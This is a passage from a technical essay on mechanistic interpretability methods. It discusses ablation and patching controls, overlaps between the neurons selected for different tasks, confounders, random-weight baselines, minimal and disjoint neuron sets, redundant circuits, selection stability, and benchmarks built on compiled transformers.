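| Predict the effect of each subset by adding up single effects | R² of 0.99, slope of 1.00 |
| Compare the subsets' effects on rephrased questions | rank correlation of 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Zero the same neurons on ten new questions | margin falls by 24% |
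| Zero random neurons on the new questions | margin rises by 1% |

No pair of neurons interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold. The same neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on each of the ten questions, and it ranked first again on each of the ten new questions when he repeated the selection.

Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with the same neurons' activations on other capital questions, instead of zeros. The margin did not change when the other question had the same correct letter, and rose by 1% when its correct answer was the other letter. Using the neurons' average activations over other capital questions also left the margin unchanged.

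Swapping questions had little effect because the activations were almost the same on every question. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average on the other questions by 0.12. Zeroing therefore changed a typical activation about 21 times as much as swapping did. If the effect is proportional to the change, swapping should lower the margin by at most about 27%/21, or 1.3%, and by less if the changes in different neurons partly cancel. This agrees with the measurements. Zeroing removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, not the information that the answer is Paris.

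A constant signal from the neurons can support the right answer on every question, probably because the neurons amplify a preference that other parts of the model have computed. If they instead added a fixed amount to the logit for "A", they would raise the margin when A is correct and lower it when B is correct. But the strongest neuron remained the strongest when Yavuz swapped the two options.

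In mediation terms, changing the question has an indirect effect close to zero through these 12 neurons, so they do not mediate the effect of the change. The comparison with random neurons could not show this, because it tests only whether the selected neurons matter more than others, which they do. Yavuz calls this control necessary but not sufficient, and recommends also replacing the activations with values from other inputs. The result then depends on which inputs the experimenter chooses. All of Yavuz's replacements came from capital questions in the same format, so the neurons could still carry information that these questions share, such as that the answer has to be a letter. Using values from a different kind of question would test this.

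In Yavuz's second study, on questions that require two facts, values from other questions did lower the margin. When Ji and colleagues held their keystone neurons at their average activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all four benchmark scores fell to zero, just as when they zeroed the neurons. This suggests that the neurons do more than supply a constant signal, although their activations are high and stable. One difference is that Yavuz changed the activations only at the last token of the prompt, while Ji and colleagues held them constant throughout the generated answer. An activation may be nearly the same at one position across similar questions and still vary in important ways from token to token.

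### The same neurons on other tasks

Comparing tasks shows whether the selected neurons serve one behaviour or many. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, made an early comparison of this kind in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They used four tasks: arithmetic with numerals, arithmetic with number words, retrieving a number from the prompt (a typical case would be "Paul has 4 apples and 7 pens. How many pens does Paul have?"), and recalling facts. For each task, they separately patched each of the 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output in layer 19 and kept the 400 with the largest effects.

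| Tasks compared | Overlap of the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with numerals and with number words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and number retrieval | 22–23% |
| Arithmetic and factual recall | 9–10% |
| Two random rankings | 9.8% |

Two random lists of 400 coordinates, each drawn from the same 4,096, would share an average of 400 × 400/4,096, or about 39 coordinates, which is 9.8% of each list. The standard deviation is about 5.6 coordinates, or 1.4 percentage points. The overlap between arithmetic and number retrieval is about nine standard deviations above this average, while the overlap between arithmetic and factual recall is what would be expected by chance.

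Stolfo and colleagues took this as support for distinct circuits, but noted that the overlap ignores the size of the effects. If two tasks shared only their single most important coordinate, and it carried 80% of both effects, the overlap would be 0.25%. Two tasks could also share 200 coordinates that hardly affect either of them. The overlap can also be close to chance because one of the rankings is mostly noise. In GPT-J, the late MLP blocks at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the (logarithmic) MLP effects on arithmetic but only 4.2% of those on factual recall, so the factual ranking may contain little signal. One could check this by ranking the coordinates separately on two halves of the factual prompts. If the two lists of top coordinates barely overlap, a low overlap with arithmetic is only weak evidence for distinct circuits.

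Ablation avoids this problem because it measures the effect directly. Li and Subramani compared how much accuracy a task loses when they zero its own neurons with how much it loses when they zero another task's:

Specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own set − average accuracy lost without each other task's set

For MLP neurons, the gap was 29.4 percentage points when they selected the neurons with integrated gradients and 26.8 points with RelP. For sets of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, it was only 0.7 and 5.4 points. These larger components still passed the comparison with random ones on most tasks, so they would have looked task-specific from that test alone. But the sets for different tasks can differ in size, and a smaller set does less damage simply because it is smaller. The comparison between tasks is therefore an addition to the random control, not a replacement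 for it.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, then replaced those neurons' activations with values from the other prompt in each pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks in the same domain, but by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The contrast varied between domains:

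| Source of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The sets of neurons selected for different tasks overlapped by 12.9% within domains and by 3.0% across domains. Two random sets of the same size would overlap by 0.1% or less, so even tasks in different domains share many more neurons than expected by chance. This may be partly because the selected neurons are concentrated in the same layers.

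### Topic as a confounder

Tasks in the same domain often share a subject as well as a type of reasoning, so neurons that respond to the subject can look like neurons that do the reasoning. The subject is then a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, suppose that 40 of 100 replies about politics are toxic, but only 10 of 100 about cookery. A neuron whose value is 1 on all political prompts and 0 on all cookery prompts will average 0.8 on toxic replies and 0.4 on harmless ones. It looks like a toxicity neuron, although within each subject its value is the same for toxic and harmless replies.

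Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, tried to correct for this. Their method, entropy balancing, gives each prompt a weight so that, in the weighted data, the topic no longer correlates with the content of the prompt. Many sets of weights can achieve this, and the method picks the most even one by minimising

π₁ log π₁ + π₂ log π₂ + … + π_m log π_m

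where π₁ to π_m are the weights of the m prompts and add up to 1. This keeps a few prompts from dominating the result. They then estimated the average indirect effect through each MLP block from the weighted data.

Fotouhi and colleagues applied the method to two small language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, and used GPT-4 to label replies as toxic. After the adjustment, the estimated effects were spread more evenly over the MLP blocks, especially in Bloomz. They conclude that toxicity is less localised than it appears without the adjustment.

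The evidence is preliminary, as they acknowledge. They sorted the prompts into only three topics, whose toxicity rates in Bloomz were similar (8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5%), so there was little confounding to remove. They analyzed whole MLP blocks, not neurons, and did not ablate any of them to see whether toxicity fell.

Fotouhi and colleagues also argue that activation patching leaves the effect of confounders in place, but this depends on the prompts. Well-matched prompts hold the topic constant, because "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" differ only in the word under study. Topic becomes a problem when the two prompts also differ in subject matter, or when all the prompts are about one subject. In the second case, the effect is real, but the neurons may not matter for the same behaviour on other subjects. Fotouhi and colleagues' own method estimates effects from recorded activations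 without replacing any, so it is exposed to confounding, as other observational studies are.

Han and colleagues faced this objection because their physical tasks mention objects and materials, while their social tasks mention people and feelings. So they repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of these words but does no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2's neurons separated language from reasoning, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. If vocabulary alone had produced the separation in the large models, GPT-2 should have shown it too. The comparison is not conclusive, because GPT-2 is also much smaller and represents meanings less well, but direct controls for prompt similarity also suggested that vocabulary alone did not produce the separation.

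### Untrained models

A more radical control is to run the whole analysis on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. This model serves the same purpose as the dead salmon in a 2009 neuroscience experiment, from which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name. Neuroscientists put the salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they did not correct for the number of tests, a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

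The paper tests this with probes, comparing each trained model with 100 randomised versions of it. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer did they do significantly better than in the randomised models. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than in the randomised models only at the middle layers. The comparison with random weights measures what training has added, so the other layers may still contain the information. Different words have different embeddings even in an untrained model, and the word itself is often enough to identify the part of speech.

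What a comparison with a randomised model tests depends on which parts are randomised. In a study of how Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between trained and random layers was about 25 standard deviations of the random results. The trained layers therefore add something, but much of the information was already in the embeddings.

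Readable descriptions of a model's parts need this control as well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained and random transformers, had a language model describe what activates each feature, and scored how well each description predicts where its feature is active. The scores were similar for both kinds of transformer, and fell close to chance only when random vectors replaced the token embeddings. A clear label such as "plural nouns" is therefore weak evidence that training created a feature, and even weaker evidence that the model uses it. The study tested autoencoder features, but the same caution applies to labels for neurons.

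This problem affects patching less because an untrained model has almost no behaviour to explain. Vig and colleagues found almost no total effect in GPT-2 small with random weights. A ranking would still put some neurons at the top, and those neurons might account for a large percentage of that tiny effect, so the comparison should use absolute effects as well as percentages.

A model trained on something else can be a more demanding control than an untrained one. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve equations from physics, compares each network with five untrained ones and with others trained on different equations. A finding counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these controls. The study rejects the common alternative of shuffling the data. Real physical quantities vary smoothly in space and shuffled ones do not, so every smooth quantity passed the shuffling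 test, whether or not the network had learned anything about it.

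## Checking whether a smaller or different set would do, and whether the effect transfers

Goodfire's demonstration with 18 neurons of Qwen3-32B comes from Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Removing the neurons lowered the probability of "Scar", the right answer to the riddle about *The Lion King*, to 0.24, and the model answered "Simba". When 18 random neurons were removed instead, the probability was still 0.91. The example is part of a larger argument, presented as a working hypothesis, in which Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the model's neurons have one main job if the positive and negative sides of each neuron are counted separately.

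Yavuz points out that the demonstration doesn't show whether fewer or different neurons would have been enough, whether the neurons act separately or only in combination, or whether they have any effect on a rephrased riddle. The published account also omits how Goodfire chose the number of neurons and what values it substituted for the neurons' own. Any claim about these particular 18 neurons depends on these details, though Cammarata's wider argument doesn't.

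### Two-step questions in three small models

Yavuz looked for the same effect in models small enough that he could test every subset of a group. He wrote 20 questions that each require two facts. "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires knowing that the main character is Simba and that Scar killed Simba's father. Yavuz calls such a pair of facts a chain and the intermediate answer, Simba, the bridge. In another chain, the question asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, so the bridge is France and the answer is Paris.

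Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B knew nearly all the single facts but answered only about half of the two-step questions, and a typical mistake was to give the bridge as the answer. Yavuz kept the chains that a model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1, where the margin is the logit of the answer minus the logit of the bridge. For each chain, he then took these steps:

1. Run a question about the first fact alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and save the activations at the last token.
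2. Use gradients to estimate how much each neuron would lower the margin if its saved activation replaced the one in the two-step question.
3. Patch the 300 neurons with the highest estimates, one at a time.
4. Keep the 6 with the largest measured effects and the next 6 by estimate, which gives neurons that are weak individually a chance to enter the group.
5. Patch all 4,096 subsets of these 12 neurons.

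The table gives effects as multiples of the margin. At 1 the two answers are tied, and above 1 the model scores the bridge higher, which Yavuz counts as a flip.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Chains flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Chains flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated answer starts with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
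| Median effect of the 12 neurons | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| The same, with values from an unrelated chain | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The fifth and sixth rows show that part of the effect does not depend on Simba. When Yavuz patched the 12 neurons with their activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by about half as much. The amount varied greatly between chains. For Qwen, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from 0.02 to 1.40, so in some chains disruption alone may be enough to flip the answer. The matching patch seems to have a specific effect too, since it raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 as well as lowering the answer's by 3.7. Reporting the bridge's logit under the unrelated patch would show how much of that rise depends on the matching source.

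The neurons' effects were nearly additive. A typical subset had about 80% of the effect predicted by summing its neurons' individual effects, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold. But he ran the models at low numerical precision, which produced errors of up to 0.5 logits, and set the threshold to at least three times the error. An interaction of one logit could therefore go uncounted in the noisiest model.

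### Minimal and disjoint sets

A set of neurons is minimal if it passes a given test and no smaller set made from its members does. Here the test is whether patching the set flips the answer. For a group of about a dozen neurons, one can find every minimal set directly:

1. Patch every subset and mark the ones that flip the answer.
2. Go through the marked subsets from smallest to largest, and keep each one that doesn't contain a set already kept.
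3. Compare the kept sets in pairs. Two sets are disjoint if they have no neuron in common.

As an invented example, suppose that neurons A, B, C and D lower the margin by 3, 2, 2 and 1 logits, and that their effects add up exactly. The minimal sets depend on how large the margin was to begin with:

| Margin | Minimal flipping sets | Disjoint pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | AB, AC, AD, BC | AD and BC |
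| 4.5 | AB, AC, BCD | none |

Both rows use the same neurons, but only the first has two disjoint sets that can each change the answer. When effects are additive and in the same direction, two such sets can exist only if the group's total effect is more than twice the margin. The total here is 8, which is more than twice the first row's margin of 3.5 but less than twice the second row's margin of 4.5.

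On the Lion King chain, the smallest flipping subset had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. Across all flipped chains, it ranged from 1 to 6 neurons in Qwen, 1 to 8 in Llama and 1 to 7 in Gemma, so the full group of 12 was never necessary. Disjoint flipping subsets existed in 3 of the 10 flipped chains in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. They were possible in Gemma even though the median effect was less than twice the margin, because the effects were slightly less than additive and half of a group can therefore produce more than half of the group's effect.

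Yavuz also noticed that disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident, as the invented example would suggest. They existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. He treats the finding as exploratory because he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen, and because the chains with large margins may differ from the others in further ways. If the finding holds up, whether several different sets will do depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer.

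The disjoint sets still need to be checked by generating text, because Yavuz identified them only from the logits of the answer and the bridge. He did generate text for four of the four-neuron subsets on the Lion King chain in Qwen. All four produced "Simba", but they shared two neurons, so they were not disjoint.

All these counts apply only to the 12 candidates. A smaller flipping set might exist elsewhere in the model, particularly one whose members have no effect individually. Yavuz also patched only the last token of the prompt, in models at most about a twentieth the size of Qwen3-32B. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep active on each token for its predictions to stay almost the same. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty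 times as many as the smallest. The small groups Yavuz found may therefore not be typical of larger models.

### When there are too many subsets

Testing every subset soon becomes impossible. A group of 30 neurons has about a billion subsets, and a group of 200 has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Faster searches exist, but the sets they find are minimal only in a weaker sense. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four senses, using a toy network with binary inputs x₁ and x₂ and six components:

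| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 |

XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with XOR, so equal values cancel in pairs and the output is x₂. A set of components passes the test if combining only its members also gives x₂ on every input.

| Term | Requirement for a set that passes | Example |
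|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular member makes it fail | 1 and 6 |
| Locally minimal | removing any one member makes it fail | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any combination of members makes it fail | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no set with fewer members passes | 1 |

Yavuz uses the third definition. He first checked his sets by removing one neuron at a time, which shows only that they meet the second definition, and he later corrected this.

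The quickest method is a binary search along a ranking. If the top 200 neurons pass the test, the next step is to test the top 100, then the top 50 if those pass or the top 150 if they fail, and so on. It takes about eight tests to find a place in the ranking where the set passes with its last neuron and fails without it. This set is quasi-minimal, so it may still include many neurons that do nothing.

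Greedy removal gives a stronger result. The experimenter leaves out one neuron at a time, drops it for good if the rest still passes, and repeats this until no single neuron can be removed. For 200 neurons, this takes at most 20,100 tests. The resulting set is locally minimal, but it can still be much larger than the smallest set that passes. In the XOR network, greedy removal drops component 6 and then stops because removing any one of the other five changes the output, even though component 1 alone would be enough.

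Greedy removal gets stuck there because the components cancel in pairs, so the set can still pass without both members of a pair but fail without just one. This can't happen if the test is monotone, meaning that adding neurons to a passing set never makes it fail. If a set still passed after two neurons were removed together, it would also pass with one of them put back, so greedy removal would already have removed the other. With a monotone test, a single pass through the list, 200 tests in this case, finds a subset-minimal set. Neurons that oppose the effect make a test non-monotone, so it helps to exclude them from the candidates.

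Greedy removal finds only one minimal set, and which one it finds depends on the order in which it tries the neurons. Running it in several random orders will often reveal others. To look for a disjoint set, the experimenter can exclude the neurons already found and search among the rest. If that search fails, a disjoint set may still exist.

Hadad and colleagues also use a duality that can establish the smallest possible size of a flipping set. A set of neurons is a blocking set if leaving them all out makes the test fail, whichever others are included. In the four-neuron example with a margin of 3.5, A and B form a blocking set because C and D together lower the margin by only 3. A and C also form a blocking set, as do B, C and D. Every flipping set must include at least one neuron from each of these three sets. The smallest sets that do so are AB, AC, AD and BC, which are the minimal sets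 in the table. In a larger group, one can first search for small blocking sets, then compute the smallest set that includes a member of each. If that set passes the test, it is as small as a flipping set can be.

### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Because disjoint sets exist, a behaviour may not have a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks so small that they could list every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 reproduced the output perfectly. They then tried to describe what each neuron in a circuit computes as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, 536 different descriptions fitted each circuit.

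As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations, each a circuit with its description, rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the same network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because less of the network was idle. These counts probably exaggerate the variety, because Méloux and colleagues didn't require a circuit to be minimal. Two of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. But idle connections can't explain why they also found different algorithms that matched the network's internal states perfectly under patching.

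Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives in GPT-2 small. Their method learns which connections between attention heads and MLP blocks to keep, while setting all the others to zero. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. On the name task, this produced two circuits that each chose the right name every time:

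| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with only this circuit | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with everything except this circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits shared 96 connections, 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues found similarly low overlaps, from 5% to 11%, on eight other benchmarks. They argue that behaviours in language models generally have many separate mechanisms. Their theoretical argument is that a model has vastly more possible circuits than clearly different outputs, so many unrelated circuits must produce nearly the same output. If the right answer leads by a reasonable margin, small differences between those outputs don't change which answer ranks first.

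The 4.1% overlap between the two circuits is about twice what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 such connections, so two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 (1,158 × 1,289/32,500), an overlap of 1.9%. The circuits shared 96, even though the method penalised sharing.

The comparison with chance matters more in Chen and colleagues' next experiment, which repeated the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, 11 appeared in all 20. Each circuit kept about 3% of the connections, so 20 random circuits would have none in common. The 11 shared connections also kept more than 90% of the accuracy by themselves. The circuits therefore share a small core that can perform most of the task, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against one. The other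 900 or so connections in each circuit vary from run to run.

Chen and colleagues reduced the core further, to a path of three connections that runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to attention head L10H7, and then to the output. This path alone gave the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of its connections from the full model left the accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. They conclude that no single connection is indispensable. The whole path is harder to replace, since removing all three connections from the circuits they had found earlier lowered the average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. When they excluded the three connections from a new search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. The search succeeded only when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

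It is also doubtful that the path shows how GPT-2 normally solves the task, because L10H7 lowers the logit of the right name in the intact model. The three-connection circuit cuts off the inputs that direct this head's attention. The head may then spread its attention over the whole sentence and lower the repeated name's logit the most, because that name occurs twice. The circuit would then get the right answer by a shortcut that depends on everything else being zero.

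Stricter tests leave fewer alternative circuits. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to favour the right name with circuits that had to match the model's full output distribution. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% under the first requirement and 34% under the second. They suggest that circuits meeting the second requirement include connections that are irrelevant to the task. Another possible explanation is that many circuits can choose correctly between two names, but far fewer can match the model's full output distribution.

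Several sufficient sets may be an accurate description of a redundant model. Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are real mechanisms, but that it is a mistake to call any one of them *the* mechanism. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides independent evidence of redundancy in how models recall facts. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They also found that the model recalls facts through several paths, and that the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact. If two paths both carry the fact, a method that returns only one of them is incomplete.

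Redundancy and shortcuts can look the same in a test that zeroes the rest of the model. To tell them apart, the experimenter can corrupt each of the two sets separately in the intact model, then both together. If the sets are redundant, corrupting both should do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. If corrupting one set makes no difference even when the other is corrupted, that set probably works only in isolation.

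How much uniqueness matters also depends on the purpose, as Méloux and colleagues discuss. Changing an answer requires only one set of neurons that works, but removing an ability requires finding every set that can produce it. Claiming that the model computes its answer in a particular set requires ruling out the alternatives.

### Stability across prompts, seeds and data splits

Different sets can also come from the selection procedure. If a ranking is noisy, it will return a different list each time even if the model has only one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, which needs a measure of uncertainty like any other estimate. They reran several attribution methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B while changing one part of the procedure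 at a time:

| What changes between runs | What a low overlap suggests |
|---|---|
| The random seed | the search stops at one of several solutions |
| The sample of prompts | there are too few prompts, or effects differ greatly between them |
| The wording | the selection depends on the phrasing as well as the task |
| The corruption, the estimate or the way of averaging | the selection depends on the method |

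The circuits were unstable under almost all of these changes. Gradient estimates were only part of the cause. In GPT-2 small, exact patching effects on the name task also varied widely between prompts, so averaging them over a limited sample left the ranking uncertain.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard resampled the prompts with the bootstrap: they drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and repeated the whole selection on each. This is convenient when prompts are scarce, but it makes a selection look more stable than it is. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original prompts on average, so two samples share many prompts. Splitting the data into two halves that share no prompts is a stricter test.

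The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It can look low even when the agreement is substantial. For example, two lists of 200 neurons that share 100 have an index of 100/300, or 0.33, but two random lists of 200 from the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would share less than 0.1 neurons on average. If both random lists come from the same layer of 14,336 neurons, the average is 2.8, so here too the random lists should have the same number of neurons from each layer as the real ones.

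With so many candidate neurons, two lists can easily overlap more than expected by chance. Two lists of 200 neurons that share 20 are far above the chance level, but 90% of the neurons in each list are missing from the other. The experimenter should therefore report both the overlap index and its chance level.

A more informative summary is the share of resamples in which each neuron appears. Blicharz and Grunwald used a version of this for BERT, requiring a coordinate to appear in at least 12 of 15 selections. Suppose the cut-off is an average effect of 0.030 and a neuron's true average is 0.031, with a standard error of 0.005. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this neuron will make the list in about 58% of resamples, while one with an average of 0.045 will almost always make it. When many neurons lie close to the cut-off, the list can change a lot while the joint effect changes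 little. One can check this by patching the set selected from each half of the data on the other half's prompts. If both sets have similar effects, the neurons that differ between them are largely interchangeable.

Better methods can remove some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares a new estimator, CEAP, with a standard one based on integrated gradients, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. When the prompts changed, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as the standard method's, and they were similarly faithful. The study found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so it analyses each template separately. When a dataset mixes templates, a new sample of prompts changes the mixture and can therefore change the circuit.

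*Certified Circuits* (2026) ran its method with 40 random seeds on image classifiers, for 100 kinds of image. The average overlap between runs was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable kinds. Randomness in the search therefore need not make circuits unstable, though they might be less stable with new images.

A selection can be stable and still be wrong. A gradient ranking has no random component, so it returns the same list for the same prompts, including any errors. In Yavuz's study of capital cities, the same neuron ranked first on every question, but replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from another question made no difference.

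### Transfer to rephrased and different questions

A stability check selects the neurons again, whereas a transfer test applies the original set to new prompts. Yavuz ran a transfer test on his 12-neuron groups. On other phrasings of the same two-step question, the ranking of all 4,095 non-empty subsets hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects, so the average effect on the new prompts is also needed. If every effect fell by half, the correlation would still be 1, but many subsets would no longer flip the answer.

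The groups had little effect on other chains. In one test, Yavuz patched the Lion King neurons while the model answered the Eiffel Tower question, using activations from the question about which country the tower is in. The median effect across such pairs was 0.18 of the margin in Qwen, 0.09 in Llama and 0.11 in Gemma, compared with 1.52 to 1.89 on the group's own chain. On the seven chains that all three models could answer, the median effect across pairs was at most 0.03.

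This result is good evidence that the neurons are specific to their chain rather than a general mechanism for combining two facts. It doesn't rule out such a mechanism, because Yavuz selected the neurons separately for each chain. A search for a general mechanism would rank neurons by their average effect over many chains and test them on chains not used in the ranking.

Transfer to rephrasings also doesn't show what the neurons represent. A neuron that only raises the logit of "Simba" would work on every phrasing of the riddle and have no effect on the Eiffel Tower question. A useful test would keep the bridge but change the second fact, for instance by asking whom the main character of *The Lion King* marries. If the same 12 neurons also changed that answer from "Nala" to "Simba", they would be promoting "Simba" as an answer regardless of what is asked about him.

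## Testing selection methods where the right answer is known

Researchers don't know in advance which neurons in a trained language model are mediators, so they can't directly check whether a selected set includes the wrong neurons or misses any. Some therefore test selection methods on models whose inner workings they designed. Others use ordinary language models and check whether patching the selected parts changes the answer as predicted.

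### Transformers compiled from programs

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. The compiler turns operations on single tokens into MLP blocks, and operations that move information between tokens into attention heads. It then arranges these parts in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.

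Their main example is the program that Miller and colleagues also used, which computes what share of the characters so far are "x". On the input "xacx", it takes two steps:

| Step | Carried out by | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this character an "x"? | first MLP block | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of "x" so far | second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. The stream has 14 dimensions here, 12 for the input and one for the result of each step. The model's other attention layer and MLP block do nothing, so a method that selects either has made a mistake. Because the compiler sets every weight, researchers can in principle trace the calculation down to single hidden neurons.

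In compiled models, unlike trained ones, most weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. The model above worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. But a compressed model that sorts numbers encoded the target positions differently from the uncompressed model, so the original program no longer described it exactly, even though its accuracy was almost perfect.

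### Precision and recall of a selected set

When the true neurons are known, two numbers describe how well a selected set matches them:

Precision = true neurons in the selected set / all neurons in the selected set

Recall = true neurons in the selected set / all true neurons

Suppose that a compiled model has 100 hidden neurons, of which the program uses 8, and that a method ranks all 100:

| Neurons selected | True neurons among them | Precision | Recall |
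|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

A random set of 10 would have an average precision of 0.08 and an average recall of 0.10, so the method does much better than chance. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because selecting no neurons would classify 92 of the 100 correctly. Faithfulness would also be an incomplete measure, because adding neurons that do nothing lowers precision but leaves faithfulness unchanged.

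Many studies summarise the whole ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true component ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random ranking scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

### Models trained to have a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built models with known circuits but more realistic weights. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 to follow compiled programs and one to follow a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for the name task. For the compiled programs, they first assigned each part of the program to an attention head or MLP block in the new model. Training then penalised three kinds of error:

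1. The model gives a wrong answer on an ordinary input.
2. Patching a component that has a role in the program gives a different answer from patching its counterpart in the compiled model.
3. Patching a component that has no role changes the answer.

Gupta and colleagues added the third penalty to an earlier training method. Without it, the models passed the second test, but components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. The researchers trained their 16 main models until the models had perfect validation scores on both patching tests.

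The third penalty doesn't stop a component outside the circuit from adding a constant, because patching a constant output changes nothing. Only the components in the circuit had an effect when mean-ablated, but others also had an effect when zero-ablated. Yavuz's capital-city neurons supplied a similar, nearly constant signal. A method based on zero ablation may therefore select components that count as errors even though the model depends on them.

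On the 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by how well they rank the true connections. ACDC, which removes connections whose ablation makes little difference, did significantly better than all the others except attribution patching with integrated gradients. Plain attribution patching did poorly, and the researchers suspect this is because training the models to perfect scores left very small gradients.

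Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, since a method that fails on such small models is unlikely to succeed on large ones. The small gradients weaken this argument, because they may make gradient methods fail here for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models.

### Compiled models have almost no interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues raise the main objection to these tests. They measured the interaction between each mediator and the rest of the model in all 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of the programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every mediator and every pair of inputs. Even in the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the mediator changed the output.

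This result occurs because the variables are stored in separate dimensions, so patching one affects only the operations that read it. An interaction can arise only if one of these operations also reads something else that differs between the two inputs, for example when it compares two counts.

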